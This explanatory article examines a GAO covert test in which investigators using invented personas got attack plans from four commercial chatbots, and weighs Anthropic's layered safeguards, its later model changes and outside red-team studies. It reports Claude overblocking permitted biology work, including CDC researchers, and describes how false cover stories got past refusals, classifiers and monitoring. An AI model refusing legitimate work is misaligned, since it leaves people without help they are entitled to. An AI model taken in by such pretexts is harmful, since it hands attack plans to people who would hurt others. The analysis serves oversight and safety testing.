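Anthropic has also cooperated with government testers from the start of their work. CyberScoop reports that these testers found a bypass of Claude's safeguards so serious that Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard architecture instead of patching the one vulnerability. The company said it had learned that giving government testers deeper access could lead to more sophisticated discoveries.

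A company that takes part in the testing can see what the testers did and start fixing the problems, so a dispute over verification is much less likely. But a company that knows which accounts belong to the testers may treat them differently, even unintentionally. The companies treated the GAO's covert accounts like any customer's. An agency could get most of both benefits by testing in secret and then giving each company the complete record of its own test.

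The dispute matters less to the public than to the engineers who would have to fix the problem, because Anthropic has already conceded that this kind of bypass is possible. Without the conversation, Anthropic's engineers could not tell whether the model misjudged the request, a classifier missed the answer, or the harm built up over several answers that each looked acceptable.

### How layered protection works

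Anthropic's main defense is that it chooses to "layer protections to increase the chances of preventing misuse", according to FedScoop. All four companies told the GAO that they have multiple layers of security to catch wrongdoing, ABC News reports.

The first safeguard is the model itself, which can refuse a harmful request before the user learns anything. But the model has to infer the user's purpose largely from what the user writes. Brinsa identifies this as the central weakness, since the attacker writes the text that the safeguard relies on.

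If the model complies, a classifier may still block the answer. It can look for dangerous content, such as bomb-making instructions, regardless of the reason the user gave, which gives it an advantage over the model's own judgment. It is less useful against information such as a city map or the date of a concert, which is harmless in almost every conversation.

Account monitoring software looks for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations, such as a long run of refused requests, and staff can then examine the account. Some other clues are becoming less useful. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind a hacking operation, because AI now supplies skills that once required a team of specialists. People who review accounts for signs of planned violence probably face a similar problem, since a detailed, competent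 plan no longer shows that the user has any training.

Staff who find a dangerous account can suspend it, which prevents follow-up questions unless the user opens another account or moves to a competitor's chatbot.

The company can also refer the case to the police, but only if someone there judges the threat credible and the company has information that helps identify the user, such as payment or connection records. An invented persona like those of the GAO's investigators makes the user harder to identify, although a paid account usually leaves more records than a free one.

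The table shows what each layer can still do once a user has a plan.

| Layer | When it normally acts | What remains possible after the user has the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | Before or during an answer | Refusing follow-up questions |
| Classifier | As a request or an answer passes through | Blocking later answers and flagging the account |
| Account monitoring | During the conversation or afterwards | Finding the conversation and alerting staff |
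| Suspension | After the company decides to act | Cutting off further help from that account |
| Referral to police | After staff judge the threat credible | Giving police a chance to stop the attack |

Only a referral can stop a person who already has everything needed for the attack. The other layers still matter if the plan is incomplete or wrong. For example, the GAO found misplaced roads on one platform's map, and an attacker who noticed such an error might go back to the chatbot for a correction. Suspending the account would at least make that harder.

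Using several safeguards helps because one can catch what another misses. If three safeguards each miss one harmful conversation in ten, independently of each other, all three will miss only one in a thousand. In practice the misses are often related, because the same false story can get past every safeguard that reads the conversation. Suppose one harmful conversation in 20 contains a story that gets past all three, and each safeguard independently misses one in ten of the rest. The combined miss rate is then about 5.1 percent, roughly fifty times as high.

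A fourth safeguard would add little protection if the same story also got past it. An extra layer helps much more if it relies on something the user cannot easily disguise, such as the content of the answers or the account's history of refusals. Anthropic's argument therefore depends much more on how different its layers are than on how many it has.

### What the later layers did in the spring tests

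The investigators got past any refusals and filters they met on all four platforms. If layered protection works as Anthropic describes, some of the companies should have caught the accounts by other means. One clearly did something like this, as Brinsa reports that it suspended the covert account, though only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing.

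Brinsa describes no such action by the fourth company. The GAO has not published which company did what, so none of this is evidence for or against Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok.

The suspension is the best evidence in the tests for layered protection, because it came after the earlier safeguards had let the plan through. With a real attacker, the company might have identified the person and called the police. It might also have only closed the account, and the attacker would still have had the plan.

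The deletions are harder to interpret because the GAO could not determine whether they were safeguards or errors. It would be a considerable coincidence if two companies had both accidentally lost parts of these particular conversations the day after testing. That makes deliberate or automatic removal somewhat more likely, but is far from proof.

Even if the deletions were safeguards, they were weak ones. A user can copy a plan in seconds, so removing it a day later works only against someone who didn't save it. A company that removes dangerous text from the user's view should also keep its own copy, because the police may need it as evidence and its engineers will need it to find out what went wrong. If the deletions were errors, only one of the four tests shows any visible sign of a later layer working.

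The speed of the tests also makes monitoring harder. Every platform produced a plan for the GAO within 12 hours. In an earlier case, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity using its model, which SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, considered fast.

The comparison is rough, since hacking and planning a physical attack look very different to a reviewer and require the model for different lengths of time. Hackers who run their operation through a chatbot need it until the end, so the company can still disrupt it by closing their accounts after two weeks. Someone planning a bombing may need the chatbot for only a day. If the company notices two weeks later, suspending the account achieves almost nothing, and the only useful step left is to contact the police, if the attack has not yet happened.

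The GAO did not design its tests to measure these later layers. The investigators stopped as soon as a platform gave them potentially feasible information, so the companies had little time to react while the accounts were active. The investigators could also easily have missed a referral to the police, because a company would have no reason to tell a suspect about it.

A test of the later layers would have to continue after the investigators received the plan. They could keep each account open for a month and occasionally ask further questions. Afterwards they could ask the company when its systems first flagged the account, when a person looked at it, and whether anyone considered calling the police. They would need to warn the police beforehand to avoid setting off a manhunt for an invented person.

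If Anthropic has identified the account from the spring test, it could publish the same information about its own response without waiting for the GAO or revealing anything about the plan. A record showing that its staff found the account within hours would support the letter's argument far better than a description of the layers does. If the record showed that nobody noticed, that would suggest the later layers mostly did not work in practice, at least for this kind of user.

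### Whether the companies control their products

In a 12-minute video interview that the GAO published on November 18, Walsh said the tests show that the products are "not fully in the control" of the companies behind them, according to FedScoop.

The companies decide when to release a model, who may use it and when to withdraw it, and they can close any account, but they cannot guarantee how the model will respond in every possible conversation. If this is what Walsh meant, Anthropic has more or less agreed with him by assuming that any single protection can be defeated. A company with full control over its model's answers would not need to assume that.

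FedScoop reports that the four companies generally noted in their comments that models make mistakes or that the technology cannot stop every harmful use. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, although the institute also found that safeguards were improving.

The two sides therefore agree that a determined person can get harmful help from a chatbot, that no single safeguard will always prevent it, and that the companies have more work to do. Anthropic also told the GAO that it "shares the interest" in understanding how people could misuse commercial AI tools.

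They differ over how reassuring the remaining safeguards are. The Stochastic Parrot points out that Walsh said the safeguards "failed", while the written report says they were triggered and the investigators got around them. Both descriptions are accurate. The written report's wording is more favorable to Anthropic's argument, because a safeguard that reacts to a dangerous request has at least produced a warning that another layer could use.

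Banks protect their customers similarly. They can't recognize every fraudulent payment in advance, so they also watch for unusual activity, freeze accounts and sometimes recover the money. These layers work well partly because banks can often reverse the damage. A chatbot company can't take back a plan once a user has read it, so most of the protection against this kind of misuse has to come from refusals and classifiers that act before the user receives an answer. The GAO's investigators got past those safeguards on all four platforms.

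Walsh judges safeguards by what the user has at the end, and by that standard Claude's failed along with the rest. The tests ended too early to judge any of the four companies on whether it would have stopped the attack itself.

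## What the companies have changed since the tests, and who has checked

All four companies told the GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Outsiders can check this only if they know what each company changed and when. Anthropic has described several changes and given their dates, but nearly all of them concern biology or hacking, which were not part of the GAO's scenarios.

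No company seems to have announced a change in response to the GAO. News coverage from the weeks after November 18 mentions none, although a company could have posted an announcement on its own website without reporters noticing. OpenAI gave the press a statement about the report, but it was about the age of the version tested and did not mention a fix.

The table lists the changes by date, with the reason each company gave.

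| Date in 2026 | Company | Change | Reason given | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic | Launched Claude Fable 5, which passes requests on some topics to a weaker model | The new model's abilities | Mainly biology and hacking |
| July 1 | Anthropic | Added a classifier to Fable 5 | An outside report of a safeguard bypass | Hacking |
| By August 7 | Anthropic | Cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent | Too many false alarms | Biology |
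| September 1 | Anthropic | Described Fable 5.1's safeguards, which leave more room for finding software flaws | New model version | Hacking |
| September 1 | OpenAI | Published a post on safeguards for its Astra models | The models' abilities, judging by the title | Not clear from the title |
| By October 16 | All four | Told the GAO that their products had improved | None in the passages quoted | Not stated |
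| November 9 | Anthropic | Launched Fable 5.2 with safeguards against misuse | New model version | Biology and hacking |

The GAO has not published when each company first heard about the covert tests, so a change's date alone does not show why the company made it. A change made in June could be a response to an early conversation with the GAO, or it could be unrelated.

### Improvements without details

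The October entry is the only one that covers Google and SpaceXAI, and it's the hardest to assess. FedScoop reports that the companies generally pointed to their existing policies and procedures, so some of what they described was probably already in place when the investigators got past it.

According to the full text of GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), company officials generally said in interviews that their companies "will continue to improve the safety of their platforms". This promise of future work is easy to confuse with the claim in the letters that the companies have already made improvements. Brinsa makes a similar complaint under the heading "Promises are not reruns".

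The companies have some good reasons to be vague. An exact description of a repaired safeguard could help an attacker look for a way around it, and could reveal whether the company's platform had produced a bomb plan or a grid plan, which the GAO chose to keep secret. But a company could still give the date of a change, or say whether it concerned explosives, attacks on infrastructure or long conversations in general.

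### Anthropic's changes between June and November

Claude Fable 5 came out within about two months of the GAO's tests. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes it as more capable than any model Anthropic had previously made generally available, and warns that people could do serious damage with it in areas such as cybersecurity. Anthropic therefore added safeguards that pass requests on some topics to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model at the time. It set these safeguards cautiously and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

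A developer usually describes its tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of the high-risk areas that the added safeguards cover. These are only examples, so explosives may be covered too.

A request passed to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, still gets an answer unless that model refuses. Passing requests down makes sense for hacking, where the strongest model may find a flaw that a weaker one would miss. It would help much less in the GAO's scenarios, because the platforms mostly assembled existing information, and a slightly weaker model could probably do that nearly as well.

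In the July 1 announcement, Anthropic (2026) responded to a report from Amazon, one of its investors, about a technique that had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the case borderline because the technique gave access only to routine defensive security work, but it worked with the government to train a new classifier against the behavior in the report. It announced the classifier 22 days after launching Fable 5.

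Anthropic set a good example of how to answer an outside finding by saying who had reported the problem, how serious it thought the problem was and what it had changed. It could disclose much the same about the GAO's test of Claude without publishing the prompts or the plan. But the July classifier is a targeted repair and may not stop a new variation.

When Fable 5 returned to general availability after an interruption, Anthropic published a detailed list of the cybersecurity harms that its classifiers are and are not meant to prevent. A similar list for violent attacks would show whether the company expects a classifier to catch a request for a bomb plan or relies on the model to refuse. Anthropic also released an early draft of a scale for rating how serious a safeguard bypass is. It had worked on the scale with its partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access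 to its strongest models to defend software and infrastructure.

Such a scale could also help with findings like the GAO's. A bypass that gives the user a public event schedule is much less serious than one that gives working instructions for a weapon, but the GAO's table has the same "yes" for both.

### When an improvement means fewer blocks

In August, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's safeguards so that the model blocked about 85 percent fewer biology requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company wanted to reduce false alarms, and it continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or an attack.

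Anthropic said it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because skilled people who want to do harm can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. The policy let Anthropic release the model for other uses, but it was hard on biologists. The Next Web gives an example of the drawbacks of such caution, reporting that Claude had blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

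So many blocks can be mistakes because dangerous questions are rare. If one biology question in 100,000 is dangerous, a classifier that catches every dangerous question but also blocks 5 percent of the harmless ones would block about 5,000 harmless questions for each dangerous one. Another classifier could cut the total number of blocks by 85 percent, to about 750, whether it still caught the dangerous question or missed it.

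The 85 percent figure therefore does not show whether Fable 5 became more or less safe, only that a company can honestly call a safeguard "improved" when it blocks less than before. The quoted parts of the four letters do not make clear whether the companies meant stricter safeguards or more accurate ones, and only stricter ones would obviously answer the GAO.

False alarms would be at least as big a problem for the GAO's scenarios, since many more people ask about cities and public events than about virology. Any company that tightened its safeguards after the tests would have faced pressure to loosen them again.

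### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

In the system card for Fable 5.1, dated September 1, Anthropic writes that the safeguards are designed to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that the new version, like Claude Opus 5, is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic described Fable 5.1's results on harmful requests as mixed compared with those of Mythos 5, which came out in June.

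Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two names refer to the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, which let the company offer it to everyone. Organizations that need the model for security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through verification programs.

Anthropic had already written its letter to the GAO by October 16, so it knew about the GAO's findings when it released Fable 5.2. Yet the safeguards it described at the top of the announcement were again for biology and cybersecurity. It may have made other changes without mentioning them there, but the announcement gives no reason to think that the new version is harder to misuse for planning a bombing.

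### Whether the changes cover bombs and the power grid

The plans the GAO obtained in its grid scenario involved a drone and firearms, not malicious code, so a classifier that looks for hacking would probably not flag them. Neither the grid scenario nor the bomb scenario involves biology. The best-documented changes since the spring therefore do not clearly cover either scenario.

Every platform resisted the investigators at first, so Claude appears to have some safeguards for these subjects. But a stronger biology safeguard is not evidence that this older protection has improved.

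Changes in how a model handles harmful requests in general are more relevant. Anthropic tests how its models handle such requests against its Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may do with Claude. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model than Mythos 5, reports that the model performs similarly overall to its predecessors, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on prompts related to the policy.

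"Similar" could be a good result if the earlier models already refused nearly everything on the test, but then the test could hardly detect the kind of weakness the GAO found. A company that tested only with prompts like the investigators' prewritten ones would have concluded that its safeguards worked.

Anthropic also updated its tests of multi-turn conversations for Sonnet 5. It reports that the model tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in the conversation, an improvement that bears directly on the GAO's method. That might have made the investigators' work harder, or it might only have led them to give a false reason sooner.

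Other safety documents deal with different dangers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, assesses alignment risk, the risk that the model itself will act against its developer's wishes. Anthropic found no new concerning properties of this kind, but a customer's lies can still mislead a model that follows its developer's wishes. The card also describes gains in scientific reasoning and in long, complex office work, which would make a failure of the safeguards more serious.

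The table of contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists five changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs what protections the company needs as its models become more capable. The closest to the GAO's scenarios is a revised threshold for developing novel biological and chemical weapons, a category that does not include homemade bombs or attacks on substations. The other four concern the automation of AI research, the dates each report covers, redactions, and how the company reviews the reports.

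It is reasonable for the company to apply its strictest safeguards to pathogens first, because a new pathogen could kill far more people than any bomb. But the GAO tested more familiar forms of violence, which far more people can attempt, and a chatbot may help those attackers just by saving them time.

The system card for Fable 5.2 covers more than biology and hacking. Mowshowitz (2026), who goes through it chapter by chapter in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes one chapter on safeguards and harmlessness, where results on violent requests would normally appear, and another on the model's safety when it carries out tasks by itself as an agent. To answer the GAO, results on violent requests would need to cover long conversations with testers who adapt to the model's replies.

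### What OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI have described

OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a September 1 post called "Path to Astra: critical capabilities and frontier safeguards". The title suggests that OpenAI wrote the post because its new models were becoming more dangerous, and does not mention the GAO. The audit had been running for about nine months by then, so OpenAI could have known about the tests, but there is no sign that they prompted the post.

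The other posts on the page from late August and September concern an incident at the AI model host Hugging Face, support for people who defend computer systems, and a campaign to copy OpenAI's models by training on their answers. These posts all predate October 16 and show that OpenAI was working on security during the period, but none is obviously connected to the use of ChatGPT to plan a physical attack.

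OpenAI has also paid particular attention to biology. The Next Web reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 as "High" for biological risk. As with Claude, a safeguard added because of those ratings might do nothing to stop the models from helping with attacks that use explosives or target the grid.

For Gemini and Grok, the public claims of improvement rest largely on the two letters. The sentences Mascaro quotes from them include no specific safeguard, date or test result. Both companies may well have made useful changes, but these statements don't show whether Gemini or Grok would still help plan a bombing.

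### Tests by outside researchers

No independent retest of the GAO's scenarios on the current products has appeared in the news coverage. Outsiders have tested chatbots in other ways, and some of those tests suggest what a retest might find.

Mowshowitz's review of the Fable 5.2 system card covers a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks by themselves. The report is about the capabilities of Mythos 5.2, so it is useful for judging how much harm that model could do without its safeguards, but it provides little evidence about whether the safeguards on Fable 5.2 would stop a determined user.

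To test safeguards, researchers at the technology company Cisco tried to obtain information about biological weapons from 15 models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, the developer of Grok. The Next Web, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that their success rates ranged from 8 to 88 percent, and that they got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, said that no model can be completely protected from a user who is persistent enough.

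Even the low end of that range supports Chang's point, since ten independent attempts at 8 percent each would give a 57 percent chance of at least one success.

Cisco's results concern biological weapons, so they are no substitute for a retest. They are still discouraging, because OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly paid special attention to this area. If researchers could get past the safeguards there, the protection against bomb plans is probably not much stronger. The comparison is uncertain, though, because the tests may have reached some models without all the classifiers and account monitoring used in the consumer products.

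The study by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate is closer in subject because it included simulated bombings. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the ten chatbots gave usable help in roughly 75 percent of responses and discouraged violence in 12 percent. Claude discouraged it in 76 percent of its responses.

Those figures predate the GAO's tests, but they could serve as a baseline. If the same researchers repeated their study now with the same scoring, they could measure the change over a full year. They would need about 60 independent responses in each round to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the rate of help from 75 to 50 percent. They would also have to add some new scenarios, in case the companies had trained their models on the published ones.

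### What the federal testers can check

US government scientists test AI models, and their access has grown. *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*, a Reuters article by Rozen and Godoy, reports that the Trump administration added Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft to a program that assesses the risks of unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic already had arrangements with the government's testers. The developers of all four platforms in the GAO study have therefore agreed to some form of federal testing.

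This is probably the most practical way to check new models for the weaknesses the GAO found. The testers see a model before the public does, so a company can fix a problem before anyone exploits it. Government scientists can also handle dangerous results more easily than most academics or journalists, and the GAO could share its prompts with them without making the prompts public.

Testing before release has its own weakness, because the companies keep changing their safeguards afterwards. Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 about three weeks after launch and had removed most of the biology blocks by early August. A government test in May could not have assessed either change. An unreleased model may also lack some of the protections the released product will have, such as monitoring of customer accounts. The GAO's method avoids both problems because it uses ordinary accounts on the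 public platforms.

The federal testers are also less independent than the GAO, which answers to Congress and did not need the companies' permission because it used accounts that anyone can open. The federal testers work for an administration that may want American AI companies to succeed, and they need those companies to give them unreleased models. A company that disliked a harsh public report might cooperate less if it were not required to take part. These pressures are a reason for caution about the program, but they do not show that anyone has softened a result.

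The program would reassure the public more if the testers published at least a brief result for each model, such as how many attempts they made in each area of danger and how many succeeded. They could do this without describing the methods. If only the company sees the results, the public still has to take its word that the new version is safer.

### Whether the GAO will test again

The GAO assessed the companies' comments in a section of its report called "Third Party Views and Our Evaluation", which runs about four pages. It has not reported testing any product released later. The agency usually follows up on its recommendations until the recipients have acted on them, but it made none in this case, so it has no ordinary reason to return to the subject.

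The GAO could repeat the tests if Congress asked. It addressed the original report to Senator Maggie Hassan as the ranking member (the most senior minority-party member) of the Joint Economic Committee. In January 2027 Hassan will have more influence as chair of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, and the GAO gives high priority to requests from committee chairs.

The first audit lasted about ten months. If a second one started in January and took as long, it would end around November 2027, when the companies would probably have replaced their models again. The agency should be able to work faster the second time, because it already has its scenarios, its experts and a method for checking the plans. It could also publish the success rates first and the longer analysis later.

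### Hassan's hearings

Senator Hassan told reporters on a conference call that one of the first hearings in the new Congress will focus on AI risks and ways to improve safety. "We need to act now," the senator said, according to Mascaro. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* also reported the planned hearings.

Hassan wants Congress to act, but the statements that Mascaro and FedScoop quote are mostly about the danger. In one, Hassan warned that a terrorist can use an AI platform to get "a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack in less than 12 hours. In another, the senator said the threat is "no longer theoretical" and that, without action by Congress, a major attack planned with AI is "a question of when — not if". Hassan does not name a bill or a particular requirement for the companies in any of these statements.

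The first warning fairly describes what the investigators got in the spring, although Hassan puts it in the present tense and nobody has repeated the tests. The prediction goes further than the evidence. The GAO showed that a person could get a plan, but it did not study how many people would try, how many would go through with an attack, or how often the police would stop them. Still, Congress can think the companies should explain what they have repaired without believing that an attack is inevitable.

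Senators could learn much more from the companies at a hearing than they have from the companies' letters so far. They could ask each company when it learned of the GAO's findings, which model version the investigators had used, and what it changed as a result. They could also ask whether the company's engineers have tried the same conversation, with variations, on the current product, and how often those attempts succeeded. If a company objected that the answers would help attackers, the committee could hear them in a closed session.

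The companies would also have to be more careful with their claims. Knowingly making a false statement to Congress can be a crime, so an executive who testified that the current version resists these attacks would want test results to support that claim. Anthropic might be able to produce some from its work on long conversations. OpenAI has at least reviewed the 325 responses from the old version, and could do the same for attempts on the new one.

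Testimony still wouldn't be an independent check, because the companies would choose which tests to describe. The committee could ask for the underlying records, by subpoena if necessary, and have the GAO or the federal testers examine them. It could also ask the testers to try the two scenarios on all four current platforms before the hearing. Even a few attempts on each would give the senators newer evidence than anything the companies or the GAO have published.
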